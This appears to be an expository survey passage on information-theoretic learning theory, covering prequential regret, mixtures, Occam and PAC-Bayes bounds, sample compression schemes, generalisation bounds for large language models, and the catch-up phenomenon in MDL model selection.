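The first sum is the learner's prequential code length, and the second is the code length under the predictor that turned out best. The definition involves no randomness, so a bound on the worst-case regret holds even if an opponent who knows the learning rule chooses the sequence.

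Koolen (2026), in *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 13*, compares the worst cases for biased coins. The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule has a regret of at most ½ log n + 1 bits, about half that of Laplace's rule when n is large. The gap is widest on constant sequences, where the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule encodes a thousand 0s in 5.8 bits and Laplace's rule needs almost 10. Laplace's rule does slightly better on balanced sequences, with 103.0 bits instead of 103.7 for the 100-symbol string, because its uniform prior gives more weight to nearly fair coins.

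The normalised maximum likelihood code has the smallest possible worst-case regret, called the minimax regret. This equals log C, where C is Shtarkov's sum. For 100 coin tosses it is 3.7 bits, while the regret of the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule can reach 4.1 bits. But the optimal code's forecasts depend on the total length of the sequence. After a first 0, it gives another 0 a probability of 0.800 if there are two tosses in total and 0.795 if there are three.

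A learner can have low regret and still have high loss. On the 100-symbol string, the learner that forecasts symbols and the one that forecasts changes both have a regret of about 3.65 bits. The first loses an average of 1.04 bits per symbol, slightly worse than not learning at all, while the second loses 0.51. Each comes close to the best predictor in its own class, but the best biased coin doesn't help predict this string. In the extreme case of fair coin flips, the regret per flip is negligible, but the loss stays near one bit per flip.

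### Mixtures of predictors

A learner can combine any finite list of predictors, often called experts, with a small guaranteed regret. Suppose there are N of them, and predictor j gives the whole sequence x the probability P_j(x). The learner uses the average

P_mix(x) = (1/N) Σ P_j(x).

A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as its largest term, so P_mix(x) ≥ (1/N) max P_j(x). Taking minus the logarithm gives

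−log P_mix(x) ≤ min_j [−log P_j(x)] + log N.

The regret is therefore at most log N bits on every sequence, however long. This is at most 10 bits for a thousand predictors and 20 bits for a million.

The learner can use this average without seeing the whole sequence. At each step it weights every predictor by the probability that the predictor gave to the data so far, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and uses them to average the predictors' next forecasts. This is Bayes' rule with equal prior weights, and the product of the resulting forecasts equals P_mix(x). With unequal prior weights w_j, the same argument bounds the regret against predictor j by −log w_j, and this bound also holds for an infinite list of predictors. Poland and Hutter's bound of ln(1/w) on the squared error of a mixture follows, because the expected squared error under the true model is no larger than the expected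 regret against that model.

For the 100-symbol string, the list might contain a fair coin and two learners that use the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule, one for symbols and one for changes. Suppose the first two runs are nine symbols long. After the first run, the symbol learner has 65% of the weight and the change learner 34%, because nine identical symbols fit a heavily biased coin. After the second run, the change learner has 99.8%. The mixture encodes the full string in 53.0 bits, which is the change learner's 51.4 bits plus log₂ 3.

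The weights do not always shift this quickly. A mixture can keep favouring a simple model after a more complex one has begun to predict better, a delay that van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij call the catch-up phenomenon.

The bound of log N can be far larger than the minimax regret when the predictors resemble each other. Shtarkov's sum adds up the highest probability that any predictor gives to each sequence. It can't exceed N, because each predictor's probabilities sum to 1. For a single toss of either a fair coin or one that lands heads 60% of the time, the sum is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so the minimax regret is log₂ 1.1 ≈ 0.14 bits, while the bound is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The class of all biased coins is infinite, but its sum for 100 tosses is only about 13.

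Mixtures also handle sources with memory. A Markov model of order k keeps a separate forecast for each of the 2^k combinations of the last k symbols. With a Krichevsky–Trofimov counter for each combination, the regret is about 2^(k−1) log n bits. For k = 10 and a million symbols, this is around 10,000 bits, or 1% of the stream. On a short stream, the counters would have too little data to be useful.

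If the right amount of memory is unknown, the learner can average over models with different amounts. Koolen describes context tree weighting, which averages over models that may use long contexts after some symbols and short ones after others. There are 458,330 such models with contexts of up to five symbols. Because the models share structure, the computation needed per symbol to find the average grows only in proportion to the length of the longest context.

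### What regret guarantees for independent data

Regret measures performance on items the learner has already seen. If the items are independent draws from one distribution, a bound on regret also gives information about performance on new ones. The risk of a predictor is its expected loss on a new item, and its excess risk is its risk minus the lowest risk in the class. Each predictor in the class is a fixed distribution p_θ.

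Suppose the learner's regret after n items is at most R on every sequence. The learner keeps the forecasts p̂₁, …, p̂ₙ that it used along the way and averages them into a single predictor p̄. For a fresh item X,

E[−log p̄(X)] ≤ (1/n) Σ E[−log p̂ₜ(X)]
= (1/n) E[Σ −log p̂ₜ(Xₜ)]
≤ min_θ E[−log p_θ(X)] + R/n.

The first step holds because the log loss of an average forecast is never more than the average of the log losses. The second step uses independence. Since p̂ₜ depends only on items before Xₜ, its expected loss is the same on Xₜ as on X. The last step applies the regret bound. The excess risk of p̄ is therefore at most R/n on average.

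This argument is called the online-to-batch conversion, and it works for any convex loss. *Efficient improper learning for online logistic regression* (2020) attributes the standard version to a 1995 paper by Helmbold and Warmuth. With 1,024 predictors and 1,000 items, a mixture has an average excess risk of at most 0.01 bits.

The bound can be loose because p̄ includes the poor early forecasts. For a biased coin and n = 1,000, dividing the Krichevsky–Trofimov bound by n gives 0.006 bits, but the rule's final forecast has a typical excess risk of only about 0.0007 bits. The two differ by a factor of order log n. *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids* (2026) acknowledges the same unnecessary factor in its own conversion, for a model that predicts yes-or-no outcomes from several variables.

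A bound that holds on average over possible samples can also fail on a particular sample. *High-Probability Risk Bounds via Sequential Predictors* (2023) shows how to modify a learner so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its excess risk is at most of order (R + γ log(1/δ))/n. The loss must be suitably curved, as log loss is, and any two losses must differ by less than a fixed limit, which determines γ. For log loss, this limit means that forecasts cannot give an outcome that might occur a probability arbitrarily close to zero.

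### What remains when the data depend on each other

With dependent data, the second step of the conversion fails. The forecast p̂ₜ was made for the situation at time t, and a later item may come from a different situation. The regret bound still holds, but it covers only the learner's next-step losses on the observed sequence. A guarantee about later data requires further assumptions, such as those in Agarwal and Duchi's result that the influence of the past fades and that the learner is stable.

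Even so, next-step forecasts can be good where ordinary estimation fails. Dawid considers normally distributed readings in which every pair has the same positive correlation, such as those from the thermometer with a fixed random offset. When a learner fits the mean, variance and correlation by maximum likelihood, its estimated mean converges to the true mean plus the offset, its estimated variance stays too small because all the readings share that offset, and its estimated correlation is always zero. Its forecasts still approach the ideal ones. With a correlation of one half and 99 readings, the ideal forecast for the next reading is the average so far, moved 1% of the way towards the true mean, while the learner's forecast is the average itself.

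By the weak prequential principle this learner succeeds. Someone who wants to know the true temperature would reasonably disagree.

A learner can also predict the next symbol well but make larger errors further ahead. Suppose a binary stream changes symbol with probability 0.01 at each step and the learner estimates this probability as 0.02. Its extra loss is 0.0045 bits per symbol. But the true probability that the symbol 50 steps ahead equals the current one is 68%, and the learner would predict 56%.

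### When an opponent chooses the order

The difference between independent and adversarial data is clearest for yes-or-no labels. The learner sees an item, predicts its label and then sees the true one. Two measures of the size of a class of labelling rules determine when learning is possible. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) defines both.

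The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of rules is the size of the largest set of items that the rules can label in every possible way. Threshold rules, which label a number 1 if it exceeds a cut-off and 0 otherwise, have VC dimension 1 because they can give a single number either label but cannot label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0. A class with finite VC dimension is learnable from independent examples.

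The Littlestone dimension replaces the set with a tree, in which the next item may depend on the labels so far. It is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every path's labels agree with some rule in the class. The opponent's halving strategy against thresholds follows such a tree. For numbers from 0 to 1, it starts with ½, then moves to ¼ if the label is 1 and ¾ if it is 0. The halving can continue forever, so thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension.

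Nick Littlestone proved in the 1980s that, if some rule in the class fits all the labels, this dimension is the smallest limit on mistakes that a deterministic learner can guarantee. *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) describes the result and a learner that achieves it, the Standard Optimal Algorithm. For each item, the algorithm groups the remaining rules by the label they give it and predicts the label whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension. The two groups can't both have the same dimension as the whole, because a tree starting with this item would then be one level deeper than that dimension allows. So each mistake leaves the remaining rules with a lower dimension than before.

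The mixture bound gives a similar guarantee for any finite class. If one of N rules is always right, its log loss is zero, and the mixture's total loss is at most log₂ N bits. A learner that predicts the most probable label under the mixture is wrong only when the true label has a probability of one half or less. Each mistake therefore adds at least one bit to the mixture's loss, so the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes.

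How useful a mixture is for predicting threshold labels depends on the order of the data. Suppose the cut-off and 1,000 numbers are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the learner averages over all cut-offs with equal weight. Thresholds can label 1,000 given numbers in only 1,001 ways, one for each position of the cut-off among them. The learner's expected total loss is the entropy of the labelling, which is at most log₂ 1001, or about 10 bits.

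The same learner loses 1,000 bits against the halving strategy, one for each item. No other learner can guarantee a smaller loss, although the best threshold loses nothing. The opponent has this advantage because it hides the next number. If the learner knew all 1,000 numbers beforehand, it could average over the 1,001 labellings and have a regret of at most 10 bits, whatever the labels and their order.

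The infinite dimension also depends on thresholds having unlimited precision. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, restate an earlier result that the worst-case number of mistakes in learning one of c ordered thresholds is exactly log₂ c, rounded down. If the threshold is one of 2^64 values that a computer can store, an opponent can force 64 mistakes but no more, so the theoretical impossibility for this class amounts to a modest number of mistakes in practice.

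Blanchard and Kpotufe study opponents with limited control over the items: at each step the opponent chooses a distribution, and the item is drawn at random from it. One possible restriction is that no region may be more than ten times as likely as under the uniform distribution. Once the learner has narrowed the cut-off to an interval of length 0.001, it can make mistakes only on numbers inside that interval, and the next number falls there with probability at most 1%. Thresholds and all other classes with finite VC dimension are learnable under this restriction. For linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of several measurements with a cut-off, Blanchard and Kpotufe prove that a single learner succeeds under every restriction that makes learning possible, without knowing which restriction applies.

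## When a short description guarantees generalisation

When examples are independent, the online-to-batch conversion turns low regret into a guarantee about new data. A short description of the learned rule also gives such a guarantee, regardless of how the learner found the rule.

### The Occam bound

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's razor*, showed that a fast method for finding a nearly shortest rule consistent with the examples is also a fast learning algorithm. For the statistical part of the argument, suppose the examples are independent draws from one distribution and have yes-or-no labels. A prefix code, fixed in advance, gives each rule h a codeword of L(h) bits. The error of a rule is the probability that it mislabels a new example.

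A rule with error above ε labels each example correctly with probability below 1 − ε. The chance that it fits all n examples is therefore below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). This covers one rule, but a learner that searches through many may find one that fits by luck. The proof therefore divides a total failure probability δ among all the rules and gives rule h the share δ · 2^(−L(h)). Setting e^(−εn) equal to this share and solving for ε gives

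ε(h) = (L(h) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

If a rule h has an error above ε(h), the chance that it fits every example is at most h's share. The chance that this happens for at least one rule is at most the sum of the shares, which is at most δ by Kraft's inequality. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h that fits all the examples has an error of at most ε(h).

With δ = 0.05 (95% confidence), the bound for a 1,000-bit rule that fits 10,000 examples is (693.1 + 3.0)/10,000, or about 7%. For a 100-bit rule it is 0.7%. A table that lists all 10,000 labels takes 10,000 bits, so its bound is 69%, which theorists call vacuous because it is worse than guessing.

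If the rule makes some mistakes on the examples, a similar proof gives

error ≤ training error + √[(L(h) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].

The square root makes this guarantee weaker. For the 1,000-bit rule, the second term is 19 percentage points. As in a two-part code, a longer rule is worthwhile only if its better fit outweighs its added length.

The analyst must fix the codewords before seeing the data. If the analyst assigned the table of labels a one-bit codeword afterwards, the formula would give an error bound of 0.04% for a rule that is useless on new examples. The search for a rule can still use the data in any way. The analyst can also build earlier knowledge into the code. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does this for language models that receive further training with automatically checked answers. The starting model is fixed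 before this training, so the code only has to describe the change in its weights.

A short description guarantees generalisation, but a rule can also generalise without one. Suppose a threshold rule has a cut-off specified to a million binary digits, all random after the twentieth. No description of the rule is much shorter than a million bits, so the bound is vacuous with 10,000 examples. But if the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, truncating the cut-off to twenty digits changes the output for fewer than one input in a million, so the full rule generalises if the truncated one does.

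The theorem also does not show that the world tends to follow simple rules. Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, objects to the common idea that such results explain or prove Occam's razor. The proof uses only the fact that few rules can have short codewords. An analyst could reserve a short codeword for a very complicated program, and if that program then fitted the data, its guarantee would be just as strong.

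### What PAC-Bayes and mutual information compress

For a neural network, the Occam bound increases with every digit used to describe the weights, including digits that make no difference to the predictions. PAC-Bayes bounds reduce this penalty because they apply to a distribution over rules instead of a single rule. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition of learning, in which a learner must have low error with high probability.

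The analyst fixes a prior distribution P over rules before seeing the data. The learner then chooses any distribution Q and predicts with a rule drawn at random from it. For losses between 0 and 1, a standard version of the bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every Q at once,

average error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √[(D(Q‖P) · ln 2 + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(Q‖P) replaces the code length. If Q puts all its weight on one rule h, the divergence is −log P(h), the length of h's codeword, and the result is almost the same as the Occam bound. If Q is spread out, the divergence is smaller. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that D(Q‖P) is the code length of a random draw from Q. The sender only has to supply a rule drawn from the right distribution, not specify a particular one.

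Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, the prior spreads each evenly between −1 and 1, and the training error hardly changes when any or all of them move by up to 0.01. The learner can choose a Q that spreads each weight evenly over an interval of width 0.02. The divergence is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits per weight, compared with 32 bits for a weight stored at ordinary precision. With 100,000 examples, the guaranteed limit on the gap between average error and average training error is 15 percentage points, down from 33 with 32-bit weights.

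Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky published a related bound in 2017 that needs no prior. It treats the training set S and the learned weights W as random variables. For losses between 0 and 1, the average generalisation gap is at most

√[I(S;W) · ln 2 / (2n)].

Here the weights are a compressed version of the training set. The gap between training and test error is small if the weights retain little information about which examples the learner saw. For example, a team might use 10,000 examples to choose among eight networks already trained on other data. The choice can carry at most 3 bits of information about the examples, so the average gap is at most about one percentage point, however many weights the networks have.

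The mutual information equals the average PAC-Bayes divergence when the prior is the distribution of W over all possible training sets, and no other prior has a lower average. But computing the mutual information requires knowing the data distribution, and the guarantee holds only on average over training sets, not for the one the learner received.

This measure can also be infinite for a learner that generalises well. For example, the average of a thousand temperature readings predicts the next reading well, but if the readings are real numbers, their exact average can contain infinitely many digits of information about them. A later variant starts with a pool of 2n examples and randomly selects half for training. It measures how much information the weights contain about the selection, given the pool. This is always finite because it can't exceed the entropy of the selection.

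Yang and colleagues point out that these quantities are hard to evaluate for large networks. Mutual information is difficult to estimate with so many weights, the variant requires a second sample, and PAC-Bayes needs a prior that reflects how the weights depend on each other. They propose the prequential regret instead, because anyone can compute it from the training run. Other researchers measure how much a network's internal representations retain about its inputs.

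### Describing a rule by a few examples

Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth proposed in 1986 that a few of the examples could describe the rule. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with points in the plane that are positive if they lie inside an unknown upright rectangle. A learner can predict with the smallest rectangle containing all the positive examples. At most four of them, one for each side, determine that rectangle, and it labels the whole sample correctly.

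A sample compression scheme consists of a compressor and a reconstructor, both fixed in advance. The compressor keeps at most k examples from any sample that some rule in the class fits, and adds at most b extra bits. The reconstructor must use only these examples and bits to produce a rule that labels every example in the original sample correctly. The limits k and b may not grow with the sample size.

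Such a scheme guarantees generalisation by nearly the same argument as before. For each fixed choice of k positions in the sample and a string of b bits, the reconstructed rule depends only on the examples in those positions. The other n − k examples are then an independent test of it. There are (n choose k) · 2^b such choices, and giving each an equal share of δ yields

error ≤ [ln (n choose k) + b · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / (n − k).

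For the rectangle and 10,000 examples, this is 0.37%. Naming four of the 10,000 examples takes about 49 bits, so the guarantee is roughly the same as for a 49-bit rule. A code chosen before seeing the data could not describe every such rectangle in 49 bits, or within any other fixed limit, because there are infinitely many. The description can refer to the data without invalidating the guarantee because the examples it leaves out still provide an independent test.

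Littlestone and Warmuth also asked whether, conversely, every learnable class of yes-or-no rules has such a scheme. A class is learnable from independent examples exactly when its VC dimension d is finite, so the scheme's size should depend only on d. About thirty years later, Moran and Yehudayoff proved in *Proper PAC learning is compressing* that every such class has a scheme of size 2^O(d), at most exponential in d.

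Their proof builds a compression scheme from a learner. For any weighting of the examples in a sample, the learner can find a rule with low weighted error from a limited number of them. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, there is then a single random mixture of such rules that labels each example correctly with probability well above one half. A majority vote over a short list of rules drawn from this mixture can label the whole sample correctly. The compressor keeps the few examples that produce each rule on the list, and the reconstructor retrains the learner on them and takes the vote. The compression size can be exponential because the list may have to be that long.

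Sally Floyd and Warmuth conjectured in 1995 that a size proportional to d is enough. In November 2026, Cai and colleagues proved a weaker form of the conjecture, that a size polynomial in d is enough. Their scheme stores on the order of d² log² d examples and d log² d extra bits. A system of AI agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof for about $344, without hints about the approach, and the researchers then simplified it.

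The new scheme also reconstructs a weighted vote, but it needs less information to identify the voters. The two sides agree beforehand on an order of all the rules in the class. The reconstructor takes most of the kept examples without their labels, lists every way that the class can label them, and picks the first rule in the order that produces each labelling. A smaller set of labelled examples, on the order of d log d, determines the weights of these rules in the vote.

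The result describes how size grows with d, and its constants are very large. For d = 1, the proof allows the scheme to keep up to about two billion examples, whereas threshold rules need only one, the largest number labelled 0. Chernikov (*Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes*, 2026) confirms that the linear conjecture remains open. No one has found a class of yes-or-no rules that needs more than d labelled examples.

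The equivalence does not extend to every kind of learning. Cai and colleagues report that, with infinitely many possible labels, there is a learnable class for which the amount every compression scheme must keep grows at a rate close to the logarithm of the sample size.

The guarantee for short rules, as distinct from short samples, also has a partial converse, in which learnability implies that a short rule fitting the sample can be found. Keinath-Esmail (2023), in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, recounts that Board and Pitt proved this in 1990 for classes closed under exception lists, meaning that adding a finite list of exceptions to a rule in the class gives another rule in the class. A learner for such a class can find a rule that is right on most of the sample and append its few mistakes as exceptions. The amended rule fits the whole sample and is still much shorter than a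 list of all the labels. In the 1990 version, the length of the rule depended on the required confidence, and Keinath-Esmail removed this dependence.

### Replacing independence

The proofs so far multiply the probabilities of fitting separate examples, which is valid only if the examples are independent. For a stream, one remedy is to assume a mixing condition like Agarwal and Duchi's. If items k steps apart are nearly independent, a stream of n items provides roughly as much evidence as n/k independent examples. With k = 100, a 1,000-bit rule would need a million items instead of 10,000 for a bound of 7%. Researchers have also tried to estimate from data how strong the dependence is, but it is unclear how to apply such estimates to neural networks, according to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024).

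Whole documents are an obvious choice of independent examples for text, but Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) note in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that modern language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. Earlier researchers obtained non-vacuous bounds with documents as examples only by compressing models more than a hundredfold, after which the models wrote ungrammatical text.

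A martingale argument avoids assumptions about how quickly dependence fades. Take a model h fixed in advance and consider the difference between its expected loss on the next item, given everything so far, and its actual loss. However strongly the items depend on each other, this difference averages zero given the past. The running total of the differences is a martingale. It behaves like the winnings of a gambler in a fair game who may choose each stake after seeing the earlier results. Azuma's inequality limits how far such a total can drift when each step is bounded. Dividing δ among the models by code length, as before, then gives

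(1/n) Σ E[loss on item t | items before t] ≤ (1/n) Σ loss on item t + Δ · √[(L(h) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)],

where Δ is the range of the loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all models at once, including one that a learner selected by training on the stream.

Dropping independence weakens the conclusion. The left side is the model's average loss when each item is redrawn but the context that preceded it in the training stream is kept, so the bound does not cover new contexts. For example, a model fitted to the thermometer with a fixed random offset can satisfy the bound with a low loss and still predict another thermometer's readings badly.

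### Bounds for language models

Lotfi and colleagues applied this argument to language models in 2024, treating tokens (words or pieces of words) as the items. Log loss has no upper limit, so they mixed each forecast with a small share of a uniform distribution over the vocabulary to make Δ finite. They obtained the code length by storing the weights at low precision and compressing them.

The bounds for the LLaMA 2 models, stored at 2 bits per weight and evaluated on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, were 4.28 bits per token with 7 billion weights, 4.51 with 13 billion and 6.39 with 70 billion. Uniform guessing has a loss of 14.97 bits per token, so all three bounds are informative. They were the first non-vacuous bounds for models that people use in practice. The larger models had a lower training loss but worse bounds, because the penalty for the size of their stored weights grew faster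 than the loss fell.

The same trade-off appears in simpler models. Lotfi and colleagues computed bounds for Markov chains, which predict each token from the last k tokens. The bound rose from 10.5 bits for k = 1 to 15.3 for k = 2 and 22.4 for k = 4, because the tables of statistics become so large. A compressed version of GPT-2 with a context of 1,024 tokens had a bound of 7.6 bits. So GPT-2's guarantee cannot come merely from learning which tokens tend to follow which.

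Finzi and colleagues obtained tighter bounds in 2025 by replacing Azuma's inequality with one that takes the variation of the loss into account. Let C be the code length per training token in nats, where a nat is 1.44 bits. The main term of the earlier bound is proportional to √C, and that of the new one to C itself, which is smaller when C is well below 1. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the gap between expected and training loss is at most

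C · ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + the loss added by lower precision,

where Σ measures how much the loss varies around the model's own expectation.

Their illustration assumes 50,000 possible tokens, 3 bits per weight and 20 training tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. Then C is about 0.1 and the bound on the gap is about 1.8 nats, or 2.6 bits, per token. Adding this to a typical training loss of around 2.9 bits guarantees a loss of at most about 5.5 bits, compared with 15.6 for guessing. The bound is loose, because the actual gap tends to be extremely small when a model is trained on its data only once or a few times.

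The bound on the loss improved with size for the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion weights. Finzi and colleagues left out the largest model because converting it to 4 bits per weight failed. At a fixed precision, C does not fall with size, so the improvement came from the training loss and the smaller terms. They also estimated from the training curves that the information in a model grows more slowly than its number of weights, but they did not provide an actual code for the model with this estimate.

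*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to encode a trained model. A student model generates candidate batches of training text from a shared random seed. A teacher model, trained on real data, selects one so that the selected text is distributed like the teacher's own, and the student trains on it. The code records only which candidate the teacher selected, and each selection takes roughly D(teacher‖student) bits to record. A receiver can repeat the student's training from these records without having the teacher. The code length depends on how much the teacher's predictions differ from the student's, and not directly on the number of weights or the entropy of the data.

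For models trained with 20 tokens per weight, the code takes around one bit per weight, and less as the models grow. The resulting bounds are tighter than those from storing weights at 4 bits, even assuming that the lower precision does no harm. They also improve with model size, partly because C now falls. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but the bound was best after about one pass and then worsened, as expected if the model was memorising.

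The guarantee applies to the student, not to the teacher that learned from the real text. The code is also longer than necessary, because it still includes bits for information that the student has since forgotten. Sending a model this way would usually be impractical, since the search for a suitable candidate takes time exponential in the divergence. The bound requires only the code length, so Qiu and colleagues calculate it without producing the message.

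## When the best compressor is not the best predictor

A generalisation bound limits how badly a model can do on new data. Choosing between models by code length also assumes that the model giving the shortest code for the data so far will predict best from now on. This assumption often holds, but total code length is a sum over past data, so the model with the smaller total may already have become the worse predictor. The assumption can also fail when no model in the class is true, or when a task depends on only a few of the bits.

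### The catch-up phenomenon

A flexible model's prequential code length includes the losses it incurred when it had little data to learn from. Van Erven (2006), in *The Momentum Problem in MDL and Bayesian Prediction*, describes two models of a coin. One fixes the probability of heads at 3/5, and the other estimates it from the tosses so far. If the true frequency is close to 3/5 but not equal to it, the fixed model predicts better at first, because the estimate is still poor. Later the estimate becomes more accurate than 3/5, but the fixed model still has the shorter total code for some time.

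A larger example shows how long this delay can last. Suppose 1,000 sensors each report one binary digit per round, in a fixed order. Each sensor has a more common digit, which it reports 60% of the time. The simple model treats every digit as a fair coin flip. The detailed model keeps a separate Krichevsky–Trofimov counter for each sensor. The table compares their expected losses with those of a forecaster who knows every sensor's more common digit.

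| Round | Simple model, extra loss per digit | Detailed model, extra loss per digit | Detailed model's total minus simple model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.029 bits | 0.069 bits | 970 bits |
| 25 | 0.029 bits | 0.028 bits | 1,200 bits |
| 60 | 0.029 bits | 0.012 bits | 810 bits |
| 100 | 0.029 bits | 0.007 bits | 20 bits |
| 200 | 0.029 bits | 0.004 bits | −2,400 bits |

The detailed model becomes the better predictor after about 25 rounds, but its total code is longer until about round 100. Selecting the model with the shorter total code therefore means using the worse predictor for about 75 rounds. Bayesian averaging does not help, because it weights the models by the same totals. At round 60, the simple model still has about 2^810 times the weight of the detailed one.

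Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, demonstrate this catch-up phenomenon on the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. They compared a model that predicts each character from the previous one with a model that uses the previous two. The first model predicted better for about 100,000 characters and built up a lead of 40,000 bits. The second caught up at about character 310,000. For the 210,000 characters in between, the Bayesian mixture followed the first model, even though the second was now predicting better, and so used about 0.19 more bits per character than the second model did.

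### Switching codes

Their remedy is to encode the data with a schedule of models instead of a single one. In the sensor example, a good schedule uses the simple model for the first 25,000 digits and the detailed model after that. The counters learn from all the digits, including those the simple model encoded, so they are already trained at the switch.

The switch distribution is a Bayesian mixture over all such schedules. One suitable prior gives a switch at item t the weight 1/(t(t + 1)), so encoding a switch at t = 25,000 takes 29 bits. Naming the two models takes 2 bits, and if each additional switch halves the prior weight, stating that there is one switch takes another 2. The whole schedule therefore takes about 33 bits. At round 100, when the two models have equal totals, the switching code is more than 1,150 bits shorter than either model's code.

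The learner can avoid listing the schedules by keeping two weights for each model, one for schedules that may still switch and another for schedules that have made their last switch. After each item, it multiplies both weights by the probability that the model gave to that item. After item n, it also takes a fraction 1/n of the weight on schedules that may still switch and redistributes it among all the models. A model that has just started to predict better therefore receives new weight at every step, without first having to make up its whole deficit. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of models times the number of items.

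With this prior, the switching code is never more than one bit longer than the ordinary mixture, because schedules that never switch have half the total weight. Van Erven and colleagues also prove that, if one of the models is true, the method settles on it with probability 1, under conditions only slightly stronger than those for ordinary Bayesian selection.

Their main interest was an old conflict in statistics between predicting well and finding the true model. Cross-validation and a related criterion, AIC, often predict best when every model on the list is only an approximation, but when a simple model is exactly true, they may keep choosing a more complex one. MDL and the Bayesian criterion BIC find the true model if there is one, but can predict less well if there is none. For example, a histogram that estimates a smooth density needs more bins as the data grow, and the catch-up phenomenon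 can delay each increase. The lowest achievable total excess loss grows as n^(1/3), and the switching code achieves this rate. Earlier work suggests that the loss from Bayesian averaging is larger by a factor of (log n)^(2/3).

Yuhong Yang proved in 2005 that in some regression problems no method can both find the true model and predict at the best possible rate. Van Erven and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that their results are compatible with Yang's because they hold the true distribution fixed while adding up the losses, whereas Yang's worst case can change with the sample size. Their method also does not suit problems with exponentially many models, such as choosing a subset of many candidate variables.

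Some Bayesians replied that the catch-up phenomenon only shows that the models or priors were bad. If the mixture expressed someone's real beliefs about the novel, that person would have to assign a probability of at most 2^(−40,000) to a 40,000-bit improvement by any rival code. Since the improvement occurred, the beliefs were wrong, and the Bayesian's advice is to find better ones. Van Erven and colleagues agree that better models are preferable, but argue that people have to work with wrong models all the time and should use them as well as they can.

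The example is a reason not to rank models by total code length when choosing which one to use next. Compression can still be the goal, since the remedy is itself a shorter code.

### When no model in the class is true

Switching helps when the best model changes with the amount of data. Misspecification causes other problems, including one for learners that plug their latest estimate into the model. Suppose measurements have variance v around an unknown mean, but every model in the class assumes a variance of 1. After t measurements, their average has an expected squared error of v/t, which adds about 0.72 · v/t bits to the expected loss on the next measurement. Over n measurements, this adds up to about (v/2) log n bits instead of the standard ½ log n. With v = 4 and n = 1,000, estimating the mean adds about 20 bits instead of 5.

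Grünwald and de Rooij proved in 2005 that this holds for a broad group of standard one-parameter models, with v replaced by the ratio of the actual variance to that of the best model in the class. Two-part, Bayesian and normalised maximum likelihood codes still have the standard extra length. In the example, a Bayesian with a flat prior on the mean forecasts with a variance of 1 + 1/t, which is larger than that of any model in the class. The extra variance exactly offsets the larger error in the mean, so the added loss is ½ log(1 + 1/t) whatever v is. Both learners end up with the same estimate of the mean, so the longer plug-in code does not indicate a worse final predictor. An analyst who compared classes by their plug-in codes could reject a good class simply because the data vary more than its models allow.

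In this case the learner at least finds the best model in its class. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford construct a problem in which learning with two-part codes or Bayesian mixtures never finds the best model, no matter how much data there is.

A fair coin flip sets each example's label to 0 or 1. Each example also has an infinite list of binary features, and rule j predicts that the label equals feature j. Feature 0 differs from the label 20% of the time, at random. The other features all equal the label on easy examples and are independent fair coin flips on hard ones. If 60% of the examples are hard, every rule except rule 0 has an error rate of 30%, so rule 0 is the best predictor.

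The two-part code names a rule, which takes roughly log j bits for rule j, and then lists the examples that the rule gets wrong. With 1,000 examples, rule 0 makes about 200 mistakes, and listing them takes about 717 bits. Any other rule has only about a 2^(−600) chance of getting all 600 or so hard examples right. But the list of rules is endless, so some rule around number 2^600 will fit every label. Naming it takes about 616 bits with Rissanen's standard code for whole numbers, and there are no mistakes to list. So the two-part code selects this rule, which gets 30% of new examples wrong.

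With more data, a different lucky rule replaces the first one. With 10,000 examples, its total is still shorter than rule 0's, at about 6,000 bits compared with 7,200. If more of the examples are hard, the selected rule's error rate can get arbitrarily close to 36%, while rule 0's stays at 20%. Grünwald and Langford prove a similar result for the full Bayesian mixture, using features that are wrong slightly more than half the time on hard examples.

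MDL's consistency theorems do not apply here because the class is misspecified. The code treats a rule as equally likely to be wrong on every example, but the lucky rules' errors all fall on hard examples. The regret guarantee for mixtures still holds. In the 1,000-example case, the mixture predicts the easy labels with near certainty and uses about one bit for each hard one, so it encodes the labels in roughly 100 bits fewer than rule 0 does. But it is guessing on the hard examples, which make up 60% of the total, and rule 0 would be right on four out of five of them.

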